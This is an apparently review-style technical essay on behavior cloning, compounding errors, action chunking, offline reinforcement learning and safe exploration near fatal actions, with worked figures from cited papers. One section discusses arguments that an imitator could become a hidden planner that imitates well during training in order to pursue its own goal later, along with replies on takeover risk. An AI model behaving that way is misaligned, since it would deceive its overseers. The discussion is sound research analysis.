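With one error per thousand steps, the clone loses 4.9 on average over a 100-step route and 18.8 over a 200-step route, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A program that labels photographs at the same error rate would make only twice as many mistakes on twice as many photographs, because a wrong label doesn't change which photograph comes next.

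Ross and Bagnell derived a bound of this kind in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write it as a loss of at most about $RH\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward in a run. If the maximum reward at every step is 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with the square of the task length. Ross and Bagnell also showed that a task with three states can reach the bound.

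A year later, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for data aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert gives the action the expert would have taken in each state the learner reached. The learner adds these states and actions to its training data and trains again. After a few rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let $\mu$ be the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause, in any state, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's loss is then at most about $\mu H \varepsilon$. If the expert can always repair a wrong action with a loss of 3, the loss in the example is 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

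A fatal action breaks this condition because it ends the run, and not even the expert can recover. In that case $\mu$ can be as large as $R$, and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. DAgger can still teach a learner to turn back when it drifts towards a fatal state, since the expert also gives advice for the states along the way.

### Does the loss have to grow with the task?

Foster and colleagues show that ordinary cloning, with the logarithmic loss most programs already use, need not do worse on longer tasks. In the simplest case, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and training chooses from a finite list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in one run out of twenty has only a 0.004% chance of matching all 200 recorded runs. The candidate that training selects therefore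 almost certainly matches the demonstrator throughout nearly every run, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

With $n$ recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ candidates, the survivor's chance of departing at all during a run is roughly $\ln|\Pi|/n$ at most, and such a run costs no more than $R$. The loss is then at most about

$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

The task length matters only through $R$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the loss grows in proportion to the length, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues prove that, in this setting, consulting the expert during training brings no further improvement without more assumptions about the policies.

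The result requires that one of the candidates be able to act exactly as the expert does and that the policy use the same rule at every step. Having to learn a separate rule for each step brings back the extra factor of $H$. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn reward, growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that length alone would not matter. As the tasks got longer, the gap between clone and expert stayed flat for the walker and shrank slightly in the game. In simplified tests on generating text, the gap was largely flat, but the results were less clear.

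The bound is less reassuring for fatal actions. If a failure has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, $R$ is 1 and the bound limits how much more often the clone fails than its demonstrator. With about 22,000 candidate policies, $\ln|\Pi|$ is 10, so a thousand recorded runs limit the extra risk to about 1% per run. Limiting it to one in ten thousand takes 100,000 runs.

The counting argument also assumes that a copy can match the expert's actions exactly. A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so every learned copy is slightly off at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert recovers well from disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for two situations.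 If the robot settles by itself after a disturbance, the exponential growth affects learners that produce smooth policies that choose each action from the current state alone. If only the expert's corrections keep the robot stable, it affects every learning algorithm trained only on the expert's own runs.

Suppose the robot's state is off by $d$. The clone responds to the wrong state, so its action is off by up to $d$ plus its own error $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the state and action errors add, and the next state is off by $2d + \varepsilon$. Starting from zero, the deviation reaches $(2^H - 1)\,\varepsilon$ after $H$ steps, so an error of one millimetre per step grows to more than a metre in ten steps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that the clone's loss does grow like $2^H$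 in some tasks with smooth dynamics.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained experts that could read the full state of a simulated robot, then copied them into policies that saw only the last three camera images. The copies could not always act as the experts did, because the images sometimes left out what the experts knew. As the runs grew from 50 steps to 450, the copies' loss per step rose strongly under cloning and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks, where the copy could represent its expert. Song and colleagues infer that the mismatch between expert and copy "may be" a more fundamental cause of this growth than a shortage of data. The inference is reasonable but tentative, because the two papers' set-ups also differ in other ways.

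The theorems don't contradict each other, since they start from different assumptions. Machines near a real cliff are least likely to meet the favourable ones, because they have continuous controls and see through cameras. They may also be less steady than their demonstrators. The clone on the ledge, for example, slipped where its demonstrator never did.

### Predicting actions in blocks

Most current robot policies predict a block of upcoming actions from one observation and carry out some or all of it before observing again. Engineers call this *action chunking*. It often raises success rates by tens of percentage points, even though the robot can't respond to anything new between observations.

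The arithmetic of compounding suggests one reason. If the state is off by $d$ when the robot looks, each of the next $k$ actions is off by at most $d + \varepsilon$, and by the end of the block the state is off by at most $(k+1)\,d + k\,\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps the worst case is

$$\bigl[(k+1)^{H/k} - 1\bigr]\,\varepsilon$$

For a task of 20 steps, that is about a million times $\varepsilon$ with single actions, 1,295 times $\varepsilon$ with blocks of five actions and 120 times $\varepsilon$ with blocks of ten. This assumes that the policy predicts the tenth action as accurately as the first.

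Zhang and colleagues prove that using blocks of actions prevents errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable by itself. Many robot arms are, because a built-in controller steers them towards the position the policy specifies. For machines that are not, they propose adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the clone can learn from how the demonstrator corrects small deviations. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. Adding noise to the steps of a demonstrator who never slips on the ledge could likewise teach the clone to step back, but it would put a human demonstrator at risk of falling.

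Lazzati and colleagues find that acting in blocks is often unnecessary. Their alternative is a policy that chooses one action at a time, but from an observation several steps old. It has the same worst-case bound as a block policy, because the older observation dates from before the latest errors. They compared the methods on two benchmarks of simulated manipulation, Libero and Robomimic:

| Task | One action at a time | Blocks | One action, old observation |
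|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| Libero, 10 tasks | 20% | 89% | 87% |
| Robomimic, Square | 69% | 85% | 81% |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% |

On the Tool Hang task, the delay accounts for only half the gain. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a block policy learns to predict each action from many earlier moments. Choosing the delay at random on every step raised success to 72%.

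People also rely on memory when they demonstrate. In one Libero task, demonstrators paused for several steps before pulling a drawer open. A policy given only the current observation cannot determine how long it has already paused. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) think demonstrators' use of memory matters more than compounding error. When they replaced human demonstrators with scripted ones that used no memory, the clones did best in all four simulated tasks with a new observation after every action or nearly every action. Adding pauses and hidden plans to one of the scripts restored the advantage of long blocks of actions.

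They tested compounding error directly on only one task, assembling a table leg. With 100 demonstrations, the clone of the memoryless script did best with blocks of four, which they attributed to compounding error. With 200 or more, the effect was small. They also tried three rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person marks where a failed run went wrong and the expert demonstrates the rest. This fixed missed insertions, but the clone still lined up the leg over and over because the corrections contained the same hesitations. However, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a task's demonstrators relied on memory and how much blocks helped. How much each cause contributes is still unsettled.

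Executing actions in blocks is dangerous near a fatal action because the agent can't respond to anything new until the block ends. According to Zeng and colleagues, leading policies act for half a second to a second without looking. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during a one-second block, as far as it would before a driver with a one-second reaction time responded. A longer memory may be a better remedy than blocks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

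### The same records, with rewards

All these methods discard the rewards. Offline reinforcement learning learns from the same kind of fixed dataset but also uses the rewards, so it can estimate values. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked when using the rewards makes a difference, including when the data come from an expert.

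They describe the data by a coefficient $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that pair appears in the record. It is 1 when the record comes from the best policy itself. For tasks in which a whole run earns at most 1, they bound the loss of each method. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)\,H}{2} + \frac{|S|\,H}{N}$$

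$$\text{offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*\,|S|\,H}{N}} + \frac{C^*\,|S|\,H}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $N$ the number of recorded steps and $H$ the effective task length, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first term for cloning is the cost of copying an imperfect demonstrator, and no amount of data removes it. Offline reinforcement learning has no such term, because the rewards show which recorded actions were worth taking.

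With 100 states, an effective length of 100, a million recorded steps and a perfect expert, the worst-case bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If $C^*$ rises from 1 to 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.51, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning barely changes. These bounds aren't forecasts, but they show how easily cloning can lose its advantage. $C^*$ can exceed 1 even with a perfect expert, for instance when the robot starts from different positions than it did in the demonstrations.

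When $C^*$ is exactly 1, neither method outperforms the other without further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some task on which its loss is at least about $|S|H/N$, and cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. All of the loss comes from states missing from the data, where both methods can only choose actions arbitrarily.

A further assumption concerns *critical states*, in which only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still reach the far door, but in the doorway it has to go straight. Formally, a state is non-critical if a large set of its actions have values within a small amount, $\varepsilon/H$, of the best. If every policy spends at most about $1/H$ of its time in critical states, a suitable offline learner does at least as well as cloning, up to a constant factor. In the hall,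 the offline learner quickly settles on any of the good actions, while the clone is trained to reproduce exactly what the demonstrator did. The two do equally well in the doorway.

The proof also assumes that the record contains every action in every state some minimum number of times. A careful expert's record would not meet this assumption, since it would have to include driving into the door frame. Kumar and colleagues name cliff walking as a task that lacks the structure they need, because every cell there is critical. So the theorem does not show an advantage for learning from rewards on routes where a wrong step at any point is fatal. But a fatal action alone doesn't make a state critical. A spot beside a drop is non-critical if most other directions are about equally good.

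In small gridworlds, cloning did best on perfect expert data, and offline reinforcement learning did much better when the starting positions changed. The larger tests used CQL, an offline method that keeps its estimates low for actions the data barely cover. The table gives success rates on expert data, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
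| Medium maze | 53% | 21% | 56% |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55% | 19% | 67% |
| Large maze | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Open drawer, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Clear an obstacle, open drawer, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% |
| Hammer, human expert | 71% | 63% | 78% |
| Door, human expert | 86% | 70% | 79% |
| Pen, human expert | 73% | 64% | 74% |

Without tuning, CQL usually did worse than cloning. With tuning, it did better in most comparisons, though cloning stayed ahead on the door and large maze tasks, and several of the differences are small given that there were only three runs. The comparison if anything favored cloning, because CQL was tuned using only recorded data, while cloning's results came from its best checkpoint.

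CQL performed better when Kumar and colleagues replaced the expert data with the same amount of data from a noisy scripted expert, which included failed attempts. Its success rates on the three grasping tasks rose to 92%, 90% and 86%, in the order of the table. On the hardest task, switching from cloning to CQL on expert data had raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, and switching from expert data to noisy data raised it by another 62. The benefit came from combining rewards with failed attempts.

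The paper also tests a compromise that uses SARSA to estimate the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour, then adjusts the cloned policy once to favour the better actions. This did considerably worse than CQL on seven Atari games with noisy data, because one adjustment is not enough when a good route has to be pieced together from parts of several bad ones.

Song and colleagues later made a similar comparison, but let their reinforcement learner act for itself rather than rely on records. Without noise in the robot's motors, DAgger copies of the all-seeing expert reached the best performance on all three tasks, and reached it sooner. With noise, reinforcement learning outperformed the copies, generally by more as the noise grew. Song and colleagues also found that the best expert to copy was one trained with more motor noise than the copy would face, which they attribute to smoother behaviour.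 An expert trained under heavier noise also has reason to keep a wider margin, which its copies would inherit, but they did not measure margins.

### What careful demonstrations leave out

The ledge shows why the data matter. A demonstrator who walks one row inland and slips on 2.5% of steps falls about once in 157 crossings. A recording of 50 crossings therefore has a 73% chance of containing no falls. In that case, it contains about a dozen slips onto the edge row, each followed by a safe step back.

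A clone trained on this record learns to walk inland and to step back after a slip. For an offline reinforcement learner, every reward in the record is −1 per step, so the detour inland appears only to waste two steps. If the learner relies on its estimates for actions missing from the record, it may well move to the edge. If it is conservative, as CQL is, it stays inland for the same reason as the clone, which is that nobody in the record walked along the edge. Its estimated values contain no information about the drop.

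A few recorded falls lower the offline learner's estimates for the edge row, which gives it a reason of its own to stay away. The clone treats them only as more examples of what to do in each state. Careful experts are therefore good to copy, but their demonstrations contain little information about danger. An agent that acts for itself can gather the missing examples of failure, but it has to fail to do so.

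### Learning to search for a way back

Imitation doesn't have to stop at cloning. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, start from the complaint that a clone learns only what the expert did in states the expert visited. Their system, SAILOR, starts with a cloned policy and lets it practise in the task. From the demonstrations and its own attempts, it learns three further parts:

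- a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to
- a reward model, which scores predicted states by how much they resemble the expert's rather than the learner's
- a critic, which estimates the total score still to come beyond the end of a plan

Before each action, the cloned policy proposes a plan of eight steps. SAILOR tries out many small changes to this plan inside the world model and scores each version by

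$$\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} \gamma^h\, \mathrm{RM}(z_{t+h}) + \gamma^k\, V(z_{t+k})$$

where $z$ is the predicted state, $\mathrm{RM}$ the reward model, $V$ the critic and $k$ the length of the plan. It carries out the first step of the best version and then plans again. From time to time it trains the cloned policy on its own corrected actions, much as DAgger does with an expert's.

Jain and colleagues compared SAILOR with plain cloning on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as stacking blocks and hanging up a tool, with 50 test runs for each of three trained agents per task. Given the same demonstrations, SAILOR did better on every task. The clone's performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations, and it still did worse than SAILOR with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had. A method that learned a reward model but no world model also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times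 as much practice.

In another test, the clone ran until it failed. The robot was then moved back to a moment when failure was not yet certain, and SAILOR took over and completed the task in the examples shown. The reset was necessary because search cannot recover from a state where failure is already certain. The reward model's scores also dropped at the point where the clone went wrong, for instance when it narrowly missed a hook.

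SAILOR therefore learns values without anyone writing a reward function. A slip that leads away from everything the expert did lowers the expected score of the states before it, just as a fall does on the ledge. Because SAILOR trains on its own attempts, these values reflect its own tendency to slip. It still has to make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. That is acceptable for a simulated arm dropping a block, but a robot training this way on a real staircase would need some other protection while it learns.

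### Whether a copy of a planner plans

A large neural network trained on demonstrations might reproduce the demonstrator's decision process rather than just a set of responses to states. The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that this could be dangerous. A flexible learner that favours simple explanations should come to approximate how people make decisions, which involves planning. The approximation won't be exact, so the learner may become a planner whose aims differ from the person's. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, and the copy might learn to plan without that limit.

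A clone that learned to plan would be an exception to the rule that clones keep their distance from danger only where their demonstrators did. It could work out for itself what would happen if it fell from a new kind of cliff. The chess network Leela copies the results of a search and represents future moves internally, which is some evidence that copying can produce look-ahead. The post is tentative, and allows that small errors in the copy may be harmless and that designers could pick models that are unlikely to plan.

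Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments of this kind. They consider whether advanced imitators could cause human extinction, but their replies are relevant to planning in general. They argue that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very badly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

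Cohen and Hutter trace one of the six arguments to Krueger (2019), and it is close to the argument in the post. In their version, "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator learns the simpler one. They answer that a learner has to explain all of its data. People plainly don't plan optimally, and a model that copies people in most situations but optimises in a few special ones is more complicated than a model that always copies them. If a slightly different model fits the data better, training will tend to find it.

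A related argument is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, which might pursue goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter accept that such a routine may exist but deny that it would act. A planner takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. The argument doesn't show that any part of the imitator would carry the plan out. Cohen and Hutter also expect the routine to plan as people do, somewhat lazily, because predicting people requires it.

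They give a different answer to the suggestion that a hidden planner might imitate well during training so that it could pursue its own goal later. While pretending, the planner would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and, as they write, "A rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to gradually remove the planner or put its capacity to better use.

These replies are strongest for situations like those in the training data, where a planner with the wrong horizon would make visible errors. They are weaker for states that no demonstrator visited, because the data can't distinguish a person's limited planning from an unlimited version that makes the same choices everywhere else. The same lack of data lets ordinary copying errors compound. Cohen and Hutter rewrote the arguments before answering them, and their version of Krueger's omits the mistaken horizon,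 which is the best example of this weakness.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that can hand decisions back to its demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. It proves that if an event, such as a fatal fall, would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit, and that the requests for help quickly become rarer. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so it doesn't rule out fatal risks that the demonstrator would take.

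An agent that copies people by simulating their planning, as Cohen and Hutter expect, could keep a sensible distance from a cliff that appeared in none of the demonstrations. But it would choose a distance that suits a person's balance, which may be too small for a robot that stumbles more often.

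## Experiments on rare and forgotten failures

Careful experts' records contain few failures, and an agent that learns by acting can end up with equally few. The agent learns the low value estimates that keep it away from danger from its failures, but it experiences fewer failures as it gets better at avoiding them.

### How many trials it takes to see one failure

Suppose a route ends in a fall once in 10,000 crossings. An agent needs 6,931 crossings for an even chance of seeing at least one fall, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, it needs to see about 25 falls, which takes around 250,000 crossings.

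A risk this small can still decide which route is best. If a fall has a penalty of 100,000, the risk lowers the average return by 10 per crossing, so a two-step detour that avoids it is well worth taking. An agent that has never fallen has learned only that the detour takes two more steps.

A single fall then makes the estimate far too high. If the learning rule moves an estimate one tenth of the way towards each new outcome, the estimated loss jumps from 0 to 10,000. Each safe crossing after that shrinks it by a tenth, and after 81 of them it is below 2, so the agent prefers the short route again. The estimate is near the correct figure of 10 only briefly as it shrinks. A much smaller learning rate would keep it closer to 10, but the agent would then respond more slowly to everything else.

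### How a neural network forgets

In a table of values, the entry for a fatal action changes only when the agent takes that action, so an agent that stops taking it keeps the low estimate. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so each update for the states the agent now visits also shifts its estimates for the states it has learned to avoid. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting.

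Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016). They used the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network. A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which typically holds the agent's recent experience. After a few crashes the agent learns to avoid them, and new, safe experience gradually replaces the crashes in the buffer. The network then no longer trains on crashes, so its value estimates for the states near them drift upward, and the agent returns to those states and crashes again.

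A larger failure penalty does not break this cycle, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the crash. Keeping all past experience only slows the cycle. If an agent has crashed 500 times in 10 million steps, about one in 625 random batches of 32 steps includes a crash.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model always trains on half of each, however rare catastrophes have become, and the danger buffer is never emptied. The DQN then learns towards

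$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the next state and $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The formula leaves out discounting.)

The paper describes $F$ as a probability, but training it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states makes its output too high. If 1% of all states are dangerous, a state with a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe gets a score of about 50%. This overestimate is probably useful because it warns the agent while the risk is still small.

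Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on Adventure Seeker, a toy problem in which the agent has two actions and a position on a line, and a catastrophe lies just past the most rewarding positions. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped failing for good within 14 attempts. The ordinary DQN kept failing for as long as it was learning.

The second test was Cart-Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A typical DQN let the pole fall 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some of the agents with fear models ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, but others did badly. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a score above 0.5 only in the last five moves before a fall, which were dead ends because the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores between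 0.1 and 0.5 early enough for the agent to act on them. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised the radius to 20. Most early episodes were shorter than that, which meant every state in them counted as dangerous, so the researchers phased in the fear factor over a million steps.

They also tested two simpler explanations. A DQN with an Expected SARSA update did not solve the problem, so the maximum in Q-learning was not the main cause. Sampling past failures more often did not improve on the DQN either.

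On Atari games, with every lost life counted as a catastrophe, the results were less uniform. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored higher and died less than the DQN. The improvement was largest in Freeway. In Seaquest, averaged over three runs, the agent scored much higher but died about as often. It died less early in training, then switched to a strategy that earned more points but lost more lives. A fear factor of 0.5 was evidently too small to outweigh the extra points.

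Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the harm the penalty can do when the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in those states, the agent loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the limit is 0.005 for a fear factor of 0.5. For a fear factor of 40 it is 0.4, a large share of the possible reward. The theorem also guarantees little on tasks where the best route runs beside the danger, because $\varepsilon$ is then large. Lipton and colleagues also expect the method to fail where one action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because the agent has no safer states to retreat to.

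### Noisy estimates and the best-looking action

Value estimates near a failure can be wrong because the agent has forgotten the failure, but also because it chooses the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose a safe action is worth −10 and a risky one −12, and both estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The risky action looks better 8% of the time. If the agent has tried the risky action so rarely that the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 5, the risky action looks better 35% of the time. With ten such risky actions, the highest of their ten estimates averages about −4.3, which is better than the true value of any available action. Q-learning then uses the highest estimate to update the value of the previous state.

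Rare failures make this worse because the agent usually underestimates their risk. If an action is fatal once in 10,000 tries, an agent that has tried it a thousand times has a 90% chance of having seen no failures. An agent choosing among many such actions will almost always find one that it has never seen fail.

The offline method CQL guards against this by keeping its value estimates low for actions the data barely cover. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, turned the same idea round. They trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the probability of failure separately from the reward, and made it err on the high side. The critic $Q_C$ minimises

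$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\bigl[Q_C(s,a)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[Q_C(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q_C(s,a) - \text{target}\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The squared term is the usual Bellman update, with the reward replaced by 1 for failure and 0 for everything else. The first term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. An action the policy has just begun to favour therefore looks dangerous until the agent has some experience of it. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

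Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the critic's estimate is below a threshold. If it isn't, the agent draws again. If none of 100 draws passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{recent failure rate})$$

where $\chi$ is the highest failure rate the designer will accept. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, it is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative, and the agent falls back on the least risky action it can find.

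Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each crossed a maze with traps. A robot arm pushed a block in two tasks, one where the block had to stay upright and one where it had to stay inside a boundary. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already stand. They compared the conservative critic with an unconstrained policy-gradient agent, the same agent with a penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimisation, and a safety critic that used several networks to measure its uncertainty. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. The results are averages over four training runs.

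Agents with a stricter limit failed less often but learned more slowly. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the untrained critic's estimates were poor. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The paper also proves that if the limit tightens at a suitable rate, total failures grow only with the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much training leads to about twice as many failures.

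### Recovery policies and states wrongly treated as doomed

When a safety critic predicts danger, the agent needs a better option than sampling another action from the same policy. Recovery RL (2021) trains a task policy to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to keep the agent safe. If the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, the recovery policy takes over.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, found a flaw in how Recovery RL measures risk. Its critic estimates the chance of failure if the task policy keeps acting. Early in training the task policy fails nearly everywhere, so the critic rates nearly every state as risky. They compare the agent to a learner driver who runs off a few narrow roads, concludes that all narrow roads are deadly, and never gets the practice that would show otherwise.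 The learner can drive on these roads safely with an instructor ready to take the wheel.

Their critic therefore estimates the chance of failure if the recovery policy acts from the next step on. A state counts as a dead end only if even the recovery policy can't avoid failure from there. In an environment without noise, where every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, an action that leads to a dead end has a discounted risk of at least $\gamma^H$, while a safe action has zero risk under the best recovery policy. A threshold of $\gamma^H$ therefore separates the two exactly. For $H = 10$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, this threshold is about 0.35.

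As before, a value should count the agent's own mistakes, but here that means the mistakes of whichever policy will be in control. Recovery RL instead counts the errors of a novice policy that will not be in control when it matters.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five navigation tasks from Safety Gym in which any violation ended the episode. The table gives the average return after training, with the number of violations during training in brackets:

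| Task | Soft actor-critic | Recovery RL | Dead-end method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2.8 (1,642) | 2.8 (311) | 2.9 (119) |
| Dynamic | 17.4 (3,330) | 7.5 (92) | 20.8 (86) |
| Point robot, more hazards | 12.6 (12,375) | 1.2 (408) | 14.1 (236) |
| Car, more hazards | 16.7 (14,850) | 1.8 (1,006) | 15.4 (786) |
| Four-legged robot, more hazards | 17.0 (31,450) | 7.0 (546) | 7.0 (706) |

With the point robot, Recovery RL lost more than nine tenths of the return because it treated safe states as doomed. The less cautious method had more violations than Recovery RL in only one task during training, but in two tasks after training. In the car task, one of those two, 9.1% of its test episodes ended in a violation, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

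The low numbers in brackets don't include the failures in the data used for initial training. Both recovery methods first trained on two million recorded steps from a simulated robot, half from ordinary soft actor-critic training and half from random actions, chosen to include many failures. The recordings also caused trouble when they contained no safe action for a state. In those cases, Zhang and colleagues let the recovery policy try an action missing from the records, because an unknown action might be safe and the known ones certainly weren't.

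During later training, the agent stores the action its task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced it, as Langlois and Everitt suggested for modified actions. Since the recovery policy earns little reward, the task policy learns to avoid triggering it.

Because the recovery policy doesn't depend on the task policy, the team could also attach it to an agent that had trained without it. On the point-robot task, this reduced the share of test episodes with a violation from 75% to zero but lowered the return from 12.6 to 10.6. On the four-legged robot, the recovery policy nearly eliminated violations but was in control for 78% of the steps.

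### Learning from failure requires failing

Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that learns about danger only from a signal when it fails has to fail a few times. Better training can reduce forgetting and overestimation, but it can't remove this need to fail. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. It can't ignore both, and trying either one risks getting stuck with low reward, so the agent can only guess, whatever its algorithm.

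Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because the agent returns to the start after each episode. A simulator makes that assumption true. Thirty thousand crossings are easy to run there, and the designer can reduce the number needed by starting runs close to the danger. If a fall takes two slips in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 100, only one run in 10,000 from the beginning ends in a fall. Runs that begin after the first slip fail once in 100, so 300 of them give a 95% chance of seeing a fall, and the Bellman equation carries the loss back to the earlier states. This works only for dangers that the designer has put into the simulator. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet real-world situations that their training did not include.

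### An emergency stop learned from demonstrations

*Mo′ States Mo′ Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses records of where an expert goes to decide when to stop a learner. The method needs only the states that the expert visits, which a video can supply. It estimates the chance that the expert reaches each state during a run, then makes the least-visited states off limits, up to a total probability $\xi$. If the learner enters one, the episode ends with no further reward.

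With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and runs of $H$ steps, the best policy that respects the stops earns at most $\xi H$ less than the expert. For $\xi = 0.01$ and runs of 100 steps, the loss is at most 1. This bound assumes exact knowledge of how often the expert visits each state. With estimates, guaranteeing that the extra error stays within 0.05 per step at 95% confidence would take nearly 6 million demonstrations on a grid of 64 states.

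One experiment used FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, in which a move to the left takes the agent left, up or down with equal probability. It made the half of the states that the expert visited least terminal, so that reaching one ended the episode. Over 100 trials, Q-learning and an actor-critic method both learned far faster than on the full grid, with only a small loss in final return. Making too many states terminal blocked the way to the goal.

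Ainsworth and colleagues measured how fast agents learned. Their stops would protect a real machine only if the machine could still stop in time. Ending the episode works as a penalty only because no reward in this setup is negative.

### Asking a supervisor for help

A supervisor can teach an agent which actions are fatal without the agent having to take them. In the simplest arrangement, a person watches every action and blocks the fatal ones. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which a person does this until a second program, trained on the person's interventions, can take over. Blocked actions also earn a negative reward, so the agent learns to avoid them. The person has to recognise every catastrophic action in time to block it.

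In later work, the supervisor, usually called the mentor, has less to do. The agent decides when to ask for help, and the mentor only shows what they would do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when this can work if the agent must ask less and less often. Because small risks add up over many rounds, they set a stricter goal than most learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per round shrink towards zero. They require the total added risk, compared with the mentor, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

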